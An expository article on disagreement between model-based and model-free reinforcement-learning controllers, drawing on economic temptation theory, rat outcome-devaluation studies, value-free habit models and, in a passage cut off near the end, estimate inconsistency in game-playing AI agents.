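# When two reinforcement-learning controllers disagree: errors about one reward, or competing interests

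## Two controllers, one reward, and what counts as temptation

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, such as a computer program, a robot, an animal or a person, can learn from rewards and penalties which actions to take. The agent observes the state of its surroundings and acts, then receives some reward and enters a new state. Its aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Broadly, it can either learn how the world works and plan ahead, or keep a running score for each action and take the one with the best score. Many agents, including people, seem to do both, and the two methods often lead to different actions.

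In the view that the neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan set out in 2005, two controllers that disagree still pursue the same ends, so at least one of them has made an error. Economists more often describe a conflicted person as two selves with rival preferences. The distinction matters because a stale estimate calls for better information, while a rival interest may call for a constraint, such as a lock on the fridge.

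### Rewards, values and the two controllers

A *reward function* assigns each outcome a number for how good it is at the moment it occurs. A *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The *value* of a state or an action is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there onward. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A state with no immediate reward can still have a high value because of the rewards that follow it.

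Values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. For an agent that will act as well as possible from the next step on, it reads:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, r is the reward that follows, and s′ is the next state. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and E averages over random outcomes. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

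Kool, Cushman and Gershman introduce the subject in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* with the choice of a route home from work. In this version, which uses invented numbers, the main road leads from the office to a crossroads with no reward, then from the crossroads to home for a reward of 10. A slow side street leads straight home for a reward of 8. With γ = 0.9, the main road is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it beats the side street.

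A *controller* is a process inside an agent that evaluates actions and proposes one. A *model-based controller* predicts the consequences of actions with a learned model and adds up the predicted rewards, which amounts to working through the Bellman equation at the moment of choice. A *model-free controller* stores one learned value per action, without representing what the action leads to. It corrects the stored value after each step by temporal-difference learning:

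new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a) ]

The bracketed term is the prediction error, the gap between the agent's new estimate and its stored one. The learning rate α sets how much of that gap the update closes.

Now roadworks begin beyond the crossroads, and the reward for driving on from there falls from 10 to 4. The driver hears about it on the radio. The model-based controller changes one entry in its model, recomputes the value of the main road as 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and proposes the side street that same evening. The model-free controller's stored value for the main road is still 9, because the announcement doesn't change it. Suppose the driver follows the model-free controller, with α = 0.5. On the first evening, the leg to the crossroads produces no error, because 0.9 × 10 equals the stored 9. On the next leg the driver gets 4 where the stored value was 10,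 so the value of driving on from the crossroads drops to 7. On the second evening, the error on the leg from the office to the crossroads is 0.9 × 7 − 9 = −2.7. This lowers the value of the main road to 7.65, and the model-free controller now prefers the side street, which is worth 8.

The 9 and the 3.6 are estimates of the same *target quantity*, the value of taking the main road and then doing as well as possible, under a single reward function and discount factor. This is therefore an *estimation disagreement*, which implies that at least one estimate is wrong. The shared target follows mathematically from the update rule. In a finite problem, the stored values converge to the solution of the Bellman equation, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Our driver stops meeting the first condition after switching to the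 side street, so the main road's value stays wrong at 7.65 indefinitely because no new trips correct it.

Looking up a stored value is fast and takes little effort, but, as Kool and colleagues explain, the controller must relearn its values through experience when the world changes. Planning adapts at once but takes time and mental effort. Experimenters can tell the two methods apart in people with the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. The participant picks one of two spaceships, then makes a second choice on the planet where it lands, which may win money. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet otherwise. Suppose a ship lands on its unusual planet and the participant wins. A model-free controller then raises the score of that ship, while a model-based controller favours the other ship because that one usually flies to the planet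 where the participant won.

People's choices show both patterns, and researchers fit a weight to describe the mixture. This mixture requires some form of *arbitration*, a rule for deciding which controller's estimate guides action. Kool and colleagues propose that the brain plans when the extra reward is worth the effort. This is harder to test with the original two-step task because, in their own simulations of it, agents that planned more did not earn more.

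Two controllers with the same reward function and discount factor can still have different targets. In a standard textbook exercise, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. It loses 1 point per step and 100 for falling off, and it moves at random one time in ten to keep exploring. The update rule above scores each move as if every later move will be the best one, so it comes to favour the short path along the edge. A related rule called Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, including random ones, and comes to favour a longer path further from the edge. Neither rule is mistaken, because one estimates the value of playing perfectly from here on and the other estimates the value of playing with some random moves. Both count a fall as the same loss. If the rate of random moves gradually falls to zero, both settle on the edge path.

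### Menus and temptation

Nothing so far involves temptation. Economists find it in how people choose which options to have later. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) begins with somebody planning lunch. In the morning she prefers a vegetarian dish, A, to a hamburger, B, but she knows that she will crave the hamburger at noon. She picks a restaurant that morning, and so a *menu*, the set of options from which she will choose later. {A} stands for a restaurant that serves only the vegetarian dish, and {A, B} for one that serves both.

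A person without cravings does not care which restaurant she goes to, since she would order A in either. If she strictly prefers {A} to {A, B}, the hamburger has a property that makes her want it off the menu, which is what *temptation* means in this theory. *Commitment* means removing or penalizing options before the moment of choice, as she does by picking the restaurant without the hamburger. If she also ranks {A, B} above {B}, she expects to resist the hamburger and to find resisting unpleasant, but if {A, B} and {B} are equally good to her, she expects to give in.

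The analysis uses menus because someone who eats hamburgers at noon may simply like them. Her choice of restaurant can rule that out, even though no record of her lunches can.

Gul and Pesendorfer put four conditions on preferences over menus. Three are close to standard in the theory of choice under risk: the ranking is complete and transitive, it is continuous, and it satisfies a version of the independence axiom. The fourth, *set betweenness*, is new. It requires that if a person likes menu X at least as much as menu Y, then the combined menu X ∪ Y is no better than X and no worse than Y. This rests on the assumptions that an option she does not choose can never help her and that only the most tempting option hurts her. A person with no temptations satisfies the stricter rule that X ∪ Y is exactly as good as X.

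The four conditions hold if and only if two functions u and v exist such that the worth of a menu X is

U(X) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y each range over everything on the menu. The function u ranks options as she would if she could commit to one of them. The function v ranks them by how tempting they are. At lunch she picks whatever maximises u + v, and the gap between the highest v on the menu and the v of her actual choice is the cost of self-control.

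Take u(A) = 1, u(B) = 0, v(A) = 0 and v(B) = 0.24. The menu {A} is worth 1 and the menu {B} is worth 0. On {A, B}, the sum u + v is 1 for the vegetarian dish and 0.24 for the hamburger, so she orders the vegetarian dish. The menu {A, B} is worth 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. She eats what she would have eaten at the other restaurant but is 0.24 worse off, which is the cost of self-control. A person with self-control has menu preferences that determine u and v on a common scale, so we can compare the 0.24 with the 1.

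Any excess of v(B) over v(A), however small, makes {A, B} worth less than {A}, so even a slight temptation makes her wish to commit. The loss equals the excess until v(B) reaches 1, where the menu is worth 0, and it grows no further after that. Her order changes only once v(B) passes 1. At v(B) = 0.9 she still orders A, though the menu is worth only 0.1. At v(B) = 1.5 she orders B, the hamburger, and {A, B} is worth 0, the same as {B}. When v(B) is between v(A) and 1, an observer at lunch would therefore see nothing unusual, even though she would pay to eat elsewhere. Gul and Pesendorfer also treat a limiting case, overwhelming temptation, in which resisting is too difficult and she always takes the most tempting option. In that case, even the smallest excess reduces the menu's value from 1 to 0.

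A person can face temptation even when u and v rank outcomes in the same order. Unless one of the two functions is constant, she has no use for commitment only when v is a rescaled copy of u (multiplied by a positive number, perhaps with a constant added). Suppose u gives three outcomes 0, 0.5 and 1, while v gives them 0, 0.4 and 1. She can choose either the middle outcome for sure or a 44% chance of the best one, with the worst outcome otherwise. The sure thing is better under u, 0.5 to 0.44, but the gamble is better under v, 0.44 to 0.4. She takes the sure thing and loses 0.04 by resisting the gamble. For nonconstant functions, any difference beyond rescaling causes such a loss on some menu, although the loss may be tiny.

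*Temptation*, a survey by Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011), collects evidence that people pay for smaller menus. In an experiment by Marco Casari, 65% of subjects reversed their choice between $100 sooner and $110 later when both dates moved. Of those who reversed, 61.5% chose to commit to the later payment when commitment was free, and 17.9% did when it cost $2. In a field experiment by Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin, 28.8% of the bank customers in the study took a savings account that locked up their money and paid no extra interest. So the demand for commitment is real, but at least in Casari's data it is rather sensitive to price. Neither result shows costly resistance like that in the lunch example, and Lipman and Pesendorfer knew of no study designed to document it.

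Set betweenness is also open to challenge. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe a dieter who likes a menu of broccoli alone best, then broccoli and chocolate, then broccoli and potato chips, and all three together least. This ranking seems sensible, but the axiom forbids it, because the menu with all three combines the second and third menus and so cannot be worse than both. The dieter might find two snacks harder to resist than one, or might be unable to predict which craving will strike. The formula therefore models only the simplest sort of temptation, and people can want a smaller menu for reasons it leaves out.

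A harder problem here is that v need not represent different ends. In a model by Larry Epstein, which the survey explains with flood insurance, u and v reflect the same tastes and differ only in their probabilities. A homeowner judges in advance that floods in the next town are no evidence about her own risk. Then the next town floods, and she is tempted to think otherwise. If her sober estimate is 1%, the tempting one is 5%, and the two carry equal weight, she buys insurance as if the risk were 3%. Before the flood, she would have preferred to commit to a policy. Her behavior looks like temptation, but it comes from a belief that a better grasp of the evidence would remove. When the survey appeared, there was no evidence that distorted beliefs actually go with a demand for commitment. A person may also want an option removed simply because she might pick it by mistake.

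### One person or two selves

Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms describe a single self with stable preferences over both menus and meals, who is unambiguously better off when the hamburger is taken off the menu. They contrast this with an older approach, which Robert Strotz began in 1955, in which the morning self and the noon self have different preferences and removing an option is a clear gain only if every self gains.

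Other economists treat the conflict as one between two parties. Thaler and Shefrin's *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1977), a working paper formally published in 1981, modelled a person as an organisation and drew on agency theory, the economics of getting someone else to act on one's behalf. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), explaining Richard Thaler's Nobel prize, described the two parties as a myopic doer and a farsighted planner. It said that people have trouble carrying out plans "even if they can compute them", which distinguishes the problem from a failure of calculation.

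In *Dynamic inconsistency and self-control*, Bénabou and Pycia (2002) turned the menu formula into such a contest. Their Doer cares only about v and their Planner about u + v. Both spend resources to get their way, and each wins with probability equal to its share of the total spending. In the lunch example, the Doer stands to gain 0.24 from the hamburger and the Planner 1 − 0.24 = 0.76 from the vegetarian dish. In equilibrium they spend in proportion to these stakes, so the Doer wins with probability 0.24. The menu's expected value under u is then 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 0 = 0.76, the same figure as before. The two figures match only if the morning's evaluation leaves out the resources the two selves spend.

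So the same menu preference fits a woman who always orders the vegetarian dish and suffers a little, and a woman who orders the hamburger about one day in four and does not suffer. Lipman and Pesendorfer report a theorem by Eddie Dekel and Lipman that any menu ranking of the Gul–Pesendorfer form also fits a person who never suffers from resisting temptation and gives in with some probability. To tell the two women apart, one must also observe what they order at lunch.

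*A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) is the version closest to reinforcement learning. It models a game between a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves, each of which lives for one period and cares only about that period. All of the selves have the same preferences over what happens within a period, so they share one reward function but have two discount factors, one of which is zero. The long-run self can change what the short-run self wants, but doing so lowers utility for both.

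In their savings example, with logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.9, a consumer who can exercise self-control without losing utility saves 90% of her wealth each period. If resisting temptation lowers her utility by as much as the momentary utility she forgoes, her best savings rate falls to about 82%. If her wealth is kept in a bank, so that the short-run self can reach only the cash withdrawn beforehand, the rate returns to 90%. A difference in horizon alone is therefore enough to make commitment valuable. Kool and colleagues list this model with psychologists' theories of habit and planning as another dual-system account. That is a fair description of the architecture, but it doesn't address whether the two systems have the same goal.

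### Three questions for every case

Two controllers have a *conflict of interest* when they would still rank outcomes differently if both knew and computed everything relevant. Three questions serve as a working test for such conflicts in the cases that follow, though no source proposes them in this form.

1. Do the controllers estimate the same target quantity?
2. Would the disagreement end if they shared all their data and had unlimited computation?
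3. Would either still want options removed after that?

For the driver the answers are yes, yes and no. Both numbers estimate the worth of the main road, and both would converge to 3.6, after which nobody would have a reason to barricade the road. The answers are the same for the homeowner, although her preferences looked like temptation at first. The saver is the opposite case, because her two selves apply different discount factors and no amount of data will change that. The bank account therefore stays useful to her. The same is true of the woman at lunch, if her v is really a taste and not a belief.

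The cliff example shows why the first question is not enough. Its two learners have different targets, but an agent with nothing left to learn no longer needs to explore, and the learners stop disagreeing once the random moves stop.

The second question is hypothetical, and in practice one can only approximate an answer, for instance by giving an agent more experience and seeing whether the gap narrows. If it does, error is the likely explanation. A gap that persists is weaker evidence of competing interests than it seems, because the driver's 7.65 would stay out of line with the planner's 3.6 for years even without a conflict of interest.

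The third question is separate from the second because two rankings can differ permanently without making commitment worth anything. If a planner can always overrule the other controller without losing anything, it has nothing to gain from a smaller menu. Here, wanting an option removed means only that the smaller menu has a higher value by the controller's own standard, so the question applies to programs as well as people. The question includes the words "after that" because ignorance and clumsiness also produce a wish for fewer options, which would disappear once they did.

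## A rat that keeps pressing for food it no longer wants

Like the driver, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food can end up with a stored value that is out of date. Psychologists create this situation deliberately with a procedure called *outcome devaluation*. They train a hungry rat to press a lever and then enter a food magazine, the recess where a pellet arrives. Next they make the pellets less desirable to the rat, either by letting it eat its fill or by pairing them with illness. Then they give it the lever again and count the presses.

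No food arrives during this test, so the rat can't learn from it that pressing now produces something unpleasant. Any rat will eventually press less when no food comes, so the experimenters compare this rat with others whose pellets kept their value. If it presses less than they do, it must have combined two facts that it learned separately, that pressing gives pellets and that pellets are now bad. Psychologists call such behavior *goal-directed*. If the rat presses just as much as the others, they call its behavior *habitual*.

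### When rats stop and when they carry on

Whether devaluing the food makes a rat press less depends on its training. After moderate training, rats press less for devalued food. After extensive training with one lever and one kind of food, devaluation no longer reduces their pressing. Daw, Niv and Dayan bring these results together in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, the 2005 paper that set out the shared-ends view.

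Extensive training does not always have this effect. If the rat can earn two different foods with two different actions, such as pressing a lever and pulling a chain, both actions stay sensitive to devaluation. Entering the magazine, the last step before eating, also seems to stay sensitive when pressing does not, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the experiment that Daw and colleagues show, the difference was significant only when the researchers pooled the normal rats with two groups that had brain lesions, and few other reports have been published.

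Lesions can make a rat's pressing either goal-directed or habitual. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, or to its supply of the chemical messenger dopamine, prevents the habit from taking over, so the rat presses less for devalued food even after long training. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, keep pressing for devalued food even after moderate training. So each controller can run the rat's behavior when the other is disabled. The planner also survives overtraining, because lesions to the infralimbic cortex restore goal-directed pressing in rats that had already formed the habit.

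### The 2005 model

Daw and colleagues asked why a brain would have two controllers and which one it should follow when they disagree. They proposed that each controller is more accurate in some circumstances, and that the brain follows the one whose estimates are more certain.

They describe the rat's task as a small tree of states. From the start, pressing the lever leads to a state where food is waiting, and entering the magazine from there leads to eating, which has a reward of 1. Entering the magazine too early yields no food and a reward of 0. An action's value is the probability of eventually getting the reward if the rat takes that action and then acts as well as possible, with no discount for delay.

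Each controller keeps a probability distribution for the value of every action, not just a best guess, and the variance of that distribution measures the uncertainty in that value. This uncertainty differs from risk. If a lever delivers food half the time and the rat knows this exactly, the outcome of a press is risky but its value is certain.

Daw and colleagues call the model-based controller *tree search*, because it finds an action's value by searching through the tree. Its value estimates are uncertain for two reasons. It has only limited evidence about the tree, and its search is error-prone because the tree in a realistic task is too big to explore in full. Daw and colleagues represent the search error as noise that builds up with each step.

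The model-free controller, or *cache*, stores a distribution over each action's value and adjusts it towards the stored value of the next state. Information about the food therefore passes back to the lever one step at a time, and the cache needs more experience than tree search to reach the same certainty. But looking up a stored value adds almost no noise.

Both controllers give old evidence less weight because the task may have changed without notice, so their uncertainty never falls to zero. This discounting adds more to the cache's uncertainty because the cache learns less from each piece of evidence.

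To arbitrate, the model takes the average value of each action from the controller with the lower variance, even if the other controller's average is higher. It then picks an action at random, with better odds for actions of higher value.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that after long training tree search has a variance of 0.005 from limited knowledge of the task, plus 0.005 for each step it searches, and that the cache has a variance of 0.012 for every action. Entering the magazine takes one step to evaluate, so tree search has a variance of 0.010 and controls that action. Pressing the lever takes two steps, which raises the variance of tree search to 0.015, so the cache controls it. Now suppose that the rat splits the same amount of training between two actions and two foods, which leaves less evidence about each action. If the variance from limited knowledge rises to 0.008 for tree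 search, and the variance of the cache rises to 0.020, tree search controls lever pressing as well, because its total variance is 0.018.

In the simulations, tree search was more certain than the cache early in training in every version of the task. With one lever and one food, the cache became more certain about the lever press as training went on, but tree search remained more certain about the magazine. With two actions and two foods, tree search remained more certain about both actions. Simulated devaluation reduced the actions that tree search controlled but not those the cache controlled, which matches the pattern in the rats.

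One principle explains a good deal here, but the fit is only qualitative, and the explanation depends heavily on the assumption that the search is noisy. Without that noise, the cache would never be more certain than the search.

The model makes one risky prediction. In some experiments, devaluation affects an action only if the rat has already tasted the food in its devalued state. The usual explanation is that tree search has to learn the food's new value. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that tasting makes tree search more certain, so that it controls the action in place of the cache. If they are right, devaluation should affect the actions of rats whose lesions have disabled the cache even if they have not tasted the devalued food.

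### Ten presses for worthless pellets

When an overtrained rat has just eaten its fill, its cached value for pressing the lever is still 1, while tree search gives a value of 0. With the variances above, the cached value has the lower variance, so the rat presses. The arbitration rule is working properly, because it picks the estimate that is likely to be more accurate, even though that estimate is wrong in this case.

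Suppose pressing now delivers pellets worth 0 to the rat, and treat pressing and eating as a single step. With a learning rate of 0.2, each press removes a fifth of the cached value. It falls from 1 to 0.8, then to 0.64, reaching 0.33 after five presses and 0.11 after ten.

How long the rat keeps pressing depends on the value of its alternatives. If grooming is worth 0.2 and the rat always takes the action with the higher value, it presses eight times, because the cached value of pressing is 0.21 after seven presses and 0.17 after eight. With each press it loses the 0.2 it could have had from grooming, or 1.6 in total. An outdated value reduces the rat's reward only when the value of some alternative lies between the outdated value and the true one. If the meal had only reduced the pellets' worth from 1 to 0.9, the cached value would still be wrong, but both controllers would select pressing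 and the rat would lose nothing.

### Does the cache still want the food?

Daw and colleagues conclude that "both controllers are pursuing identical rational ends". They contrast this with the idea from economics that emotional or impulsive influences interfere with a more rational controller, citing a 2004 paper by George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue on affective and deliberative processes. In the 2005 model, the habit system does the same job as the planner in a different way, and sometimes does it better.

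The mathematics supports this, because both distributions are about a single quantity, the probability of reward given optimal choices from then on. The model needs two controllers only because the full calculation is intractable. With unlimited computation, tree search could do everything without the cache. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making*, a later paper, states the same assumption explicitly: its two systems estimate one value function and may make different kinds of error.

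A critic could reply that the cache still has the old reward as its goal. During the test, the cached values rank pressing above grooming, and tree search ranks them the other way round. An observer would find this hard to distinguish from a conflict with a controller for which pellets are as rewarding as before.

The objection is stronger here than in the driver example, where the change was in the road. Devaluation changes how good a pellet is for the rat itself, so one could say that the cached 1 is accurate under the reward function from before devaluation, and that the two controllers have different reward functions after all.

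We can avoid this by letting the reward function depend on the rat's condition, so that a pellet is worth 1 to a hungry rat and 0 to a full one. A single function then covers both days, and the cached 1 is a mistake about today. This is really different from having a rival reward function, because the two kinds of controller would learn differently. The cache learns from the reward that the rat gets now, so its value for pressing falls towards 0 once the full rat presses and eats. If a rival reward function valued a pellet at 1 whether or not the rat was hungry, its controller's value for pressing would still be 1 after ten thousand pellets.

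The standard test can't show this difference because it provides no food, so both values would fall. A test in which pressing delivers the devalued food could show it.

Saying that the cache wants *pellets* is also a stretch, because it stores a number for pressing and nothing about what pressing leads to. Training with equally valuable sugar water would have left the same number. So the objection fails within the 2005 model, and the answers to all three questions are the same for the rat as for the driver. The two controllers share one target, better information would end their disagreement, and there is no lasting reason to take the lever away.

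### What people do when the controllers disagree

The 2005 rule is based only on certainty, but people's choices seem to depend on how much is at stake and how much effort planning takes.

Kool, Gershman and Cushman tested this in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017). They used a version of the two-step task in which planning does earn more. Each trial begins on one of two screens, each with its own pair of spaceships. In both pairs, one ship always flies to the first planet and the other to the second. A participant who has just done well on a planet can use a model of the task to get back there from either screen, but a model-free controller has to learn about each pair separately. At the start of each trial, participants learned whether the rewards would be five times larger than usual.

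High stakes made people plan more. In an analysis that let every aspect of their behavior vary with the stakes, the median weight on planning rose from 0.65 to 0.87, where 1 means pure planning. Higher stakes didn't reliably change the weight in the original two-step task, where planning earns nothing extra. People in that task had still noticed the stakes, since they chose their higher-valued option more consistently when the stakes were high. As Kool and colleagues point out, arbitration by uncertainty can't explain the increase in planning, because multiplying the rewards by five doesn't change the controllers' relative accuracy.

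People also seem to learn how useful planning is in a particular setting. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, gave 140 students the same kind of task. For one group, the starting screen changed from one trial to the next 80% of the time, so it helped to apply what they learned from one pair of ships to the other. For the other group, it stayed the same 80% of the time, so repeating whatever had just worked was usually enough. Nobody told the students about the pattern. Both groups then did an identical second phase, in which the screen changed half the time, and the first group planned more, by a moderate 0.4 standard deviations. The incentive to plan had also been small, with a correlation of only 0.17 between planning and total reward in simulations of the first group's task.

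Lei and Solway (2022), in *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, expected that if people plan when it is useful, they would plan more when the two controllers propose different actions, since only then can planning change the choice. They reanalysed two-step data from 553 people and found something close to the opposite. They separated two sorts of disagreement. *Action conflict* means that the controllers favor different ships. *Value conflict* is the size of the gap between their preferences. If the planner puts ship A ahead by 0.3 and the cache puts it ahead by 0.1, the value conflict is 0.2 and there is no action conflict. If the planner puts A ahead by 0.1 and the cache puts B ahead by 0.1, the value conflict is again 0.2, but there is also action conflict.

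Planning had less influence when the value conflict was greater. Lei and Solway found this in all four of their datasets when the controllers favored the same ship, and in three of the four when they did not. In three datasets, people also required more evidence before they chose. Lei and Solway tried to explain this as a sensible use of time and effort but couldn't get the explanation to work. The extra caution made little sense when both controllers favored the same ship.

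They also could not rule out that people were responding to something other than disagreement, because the size of the disagreement in the original task had a correlation above 0.9 with the strength of the model-free preference. I would not put much weight on any single explanation of their result, but it suggests that arbitration is more complicated than either rule.

None of these experiments directly tests whether the two controllers have the same goals. They are about how the brain combines the controllers, and two estimates can be of the same thing even if the brain combines them poorly.

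### Self-control as a decision about whether to think

Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw (2015), in *Deciding How To Decide*, extend the cost–benefit idea to self-control in general. Thinking takes time and attention that could have earned a person reward elsewhere. They suggest that the brain estimates this lost reward from the average reward it has been getting per unit of time. The benefit of thinking is how much better a considered choice would be than the automatic one.

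Suppose that thinking for two seconds would increase the reward from a person's choice by 0.3 on average. If she normally earns 0.1 per second, those two seconds are worth 0.2, so she should think. If she normally earns 0.2 per second, they are worth 0.4, so she should follow her habit. She may therefore choose differently in a rich environment than in a poor one, even though her tastes have not changed.

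Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray had already applied a rule of this kind to rats in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011). The rule explains the effect of overtraining without any comparison of noise. After hundreds of rewarded presses, the cached value is nearly always right, so deliberating rarely gains the rat enough to make up for the lost time. On this view, the overtrained rat's pressing reflects a decision not to deliberate, as Boureau and colleagues say. That decision was reasonable given the rat's experience, although it turned out badly.

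Any such rule risks a regress, because deciding whether to think is itself a kind of thinking. Boureau and colleagues avoid this by supposing that the brain relies on rough quantities that are easy to track, such as the average reward and how much difference its actions usually make. They admit that in human experiments on effort it is hard to measure either the drawbacks or the benefits, which makes this part of the theory hard to refute.

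If the theory is right, much of what looks like weakness of will can be explained without a second self. So can a preference for having fewer options. Suppose that checking whether the lever is still worth pressing reduces the rat's reward by 0.05 each time. Taking the lever away would spare the rat that loss, even though its two controllers rank every outcome the same way. If checking didn't reduce its reward, the rat would gain nothing from having the lever removed.

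The theory is less convincing about one of its main examples. In a standard laboratory test of self-control, people hold a hand in painfully cold water for as long as they can, perhaps for money. A participant may have already decided that the payment is worth the pain, but she still has to suppress the urge to pull her hand out. Boureau and colleagues count that suppression as a drawback because it occupies her attention. But more thinking would not remove the urge, which is probably closer to a Pavlovian response (an inborn reaction to a stimulus) than to an outdated estimate. The theory may predict when she will give in, but it assumes the urge without explaining it.

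### Habits that don't estimate reward

Everything so far assumes that a habit is an estimate of reward. In "Habits without values" (2019), Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed that it is not. In their account, a habit is a tendency to repeat whatever one has usually done in a given situation, however it turned out. A simple version of the learning rule is:

new H(s, a) = old H(s, a) + α · [ c − old H(s, a) ]

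H(s, a) is the strength of the habit of taking action a in state s, and α is again the learning rate. The term c is 1 if the agent has just taken action a and 0 if it has just taken a different one. The equation does not include the reward r. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes the target of learning in such models as the action the agent actually took.

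If an overtrained rat's cached value for pressing and its habit strength both start at 1, and the learning rate is 0.2, five presses for worthless pellets lower the cached value to 0.33 and leave the habit strength at 1. If the rat instead does something else five times in that situation, the habit strength falls to 0.33 and the cached value of pressing stays at 1. Either kind of habit, cached value or habit strength, explains why an overtrained rat ignores devaluation, so the classic experiments are not evidence for one over the other.

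Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) report evidence for a learning signal of this kind in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*. They trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or mostly low, and measured dopamine in the tail (the rear part) of the striatum. If dopamine there carries an *action prediction error*, the gap between the action taken and the action expected, the dopamine signal should be large when a movement is unexpected in the circumstances and shrink as the movement becomes routine.

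The researchers found that the signal accompanied movements and faded as the mice learned. It grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced one of the familiar sounds, but did not change when rewards were larger or smaller than expected. When the researchers artificially triggered dopamine release as the mice moved in response to a sound, the mice became more likely to make that movement after that sound. The mice showed no sign of enjoying the stimulation, since they did not spend more time in a place where they received it.

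The artificial stimulation is the most persuasive evidence because it shows that the signal can drive learning. The recordings need a little more caution. The researchers left out eight mice whose recordings did show responses to reward, because earlier work had found no such responses in this region. They used imaging to check the probe locations in six of the eight. Dopamine in the same region also responds to threats. The researchers did not devalue the reward, so the link to the rat at the lever is still an inference.

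In people, the best evidence comes from mistakes. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants, who learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture. They could keep the answers for two or three pictures in working memory, but with six they had to rely more on some slower process. If that process learned from reward, people should have avoided keys that had already proved wrong. But in four of the five datasets with six-picture sets, people learning those sets were no less likely to repeat an old mistake than to make a new one.

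The model that fitted best combined working memory with a slow process that strengthened whichever key the person had pressed, right or wrong. Collins found no sign of standard model-free learning. Adding model-free learning to the model made it fit less well, but it could still reproduce the pattern of mistakes, so she does not rule out that people also learn values. Her tasks were short and involved no planning over several steps, and a rat's habit after weeks of training may be different.

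A tendency to repeat actions could also look like a decision about whether planning is worth the effort. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* raises the possibility that this apparent decision is just a counter that goes up by one with every repetition. Such a counter would not easily explain why people plan more when the stakes suddenly rise, but it might explain why they plan less as a task becomes familiar.

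### What remains of the shared ends

If habits in general work like this, the 2005 claim is false as it stands, because the two controllers track different quantities. The planner estimates how much reward an action will bring, while habit strength reflects how often the rat has taken that action. After devaluation, a habit strength of 1 is not an error, because the rat has pressed the lever nearly every time.

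We would also have to abandon arbitration by uncertainty, since it compares two estimates of value and there would be only one. The brain could still arbitrate by weighing planning's benefits against the effort it takes. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* describes the competition between systems this way, with planning taking over when its accuracy is worth the time and attention.

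But different targets do not amount to a conflict of interest, which would require two rankings of outcomes. A habit strength ranks only actions, so the habit includes no preference for or against pellets.

The two controllers also still share ends in one sense. In simulations by Greenstreet and colleagues and by Collins, a value-free habit learning alone performed at chance. Alongside a controller that learned from reward, it picked up good choices, because those were the ones the agent kept making. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that such habits in effect store the long-run value of an action, even though reward never reinforces them directly. Such a habit serves the other controller's ends by copying its past decisions. The 2005 claim is therefore defensible as a description of why an animal would have habits, but not of what a habit computes.

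The practical consequences also differ. Letting the rat taste the bad pellets after each press would correct a cached value, but it wouldn't change a value-free habit unless the planner intervened and made the rat do something else. If intervening takes effort that more information or computation couldn't eliminate, the rat is better off without the lever for as long as the habit lasts. There would then be a lasting reason to remove an option even though the rat has only one set of preferences.

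## Game-playing agents whose parts disagree

Artificial agents are easier to inspect than rats. Nobody can read the stored values in a rat's brain directly, so claims about what its habits compute rest largely on how often it presses a lever. Researchers can read any number inside an artificial agent's neural network, and they know which reward trained it because they chose that reward.

Two 2022 studies looked at disagreement within a single agent. Both used Procgen, a set of arcade-style video games that generate new levels automatically, and gave each agent only one reward function. One study treated disagreement as a measure of ignorance, while the other found two parts of a network that behaved as though they had learned different goals.

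### Estimates between habit and planning

Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, studied agents that learn both a model and a value function, which assigns a stored value to each state. Such an agent can estimate a state's value in many ways. It can predict the next k steps with the model, add up the rewards, and use the stored value for everything after that:

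v_k(s) = r₁ + γ · r₂ + … + γ^(k−1) · r_k + γ^k · v(s_k)

Here r₁ to r_k are the predicted rewards, s_k is the predicted state after k steps, and v is the learned value function. When k = 0, the estimate is just the stored value v(s), so it is model-free. As k grows, more of the estimate comes from the model, and in the limit it is purely model-based.

The driver who has just heard about the roadworks still has stored values of 9 for the main road and 10 for driving on from the crossroads, but the model now predicts a reward of 4 on that second leg. With k = 0, the estimate for the main road is 9. With k = 1, it is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the model predicts only as far as the crossroads. With k = 2, it is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The standard deviation of the three estimates is about 2.5. Before the roadworks, all three estimates were 9, so the standard deviation was 0.

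True values satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, so replacing v(s) with one or more steps of correct prediction leaves the value unchanged. (The study mostly uses the version of the equation that describes the agent's current behavior, without the maximum.) If the estimates differ, the model, the value function, or both must be wrong.

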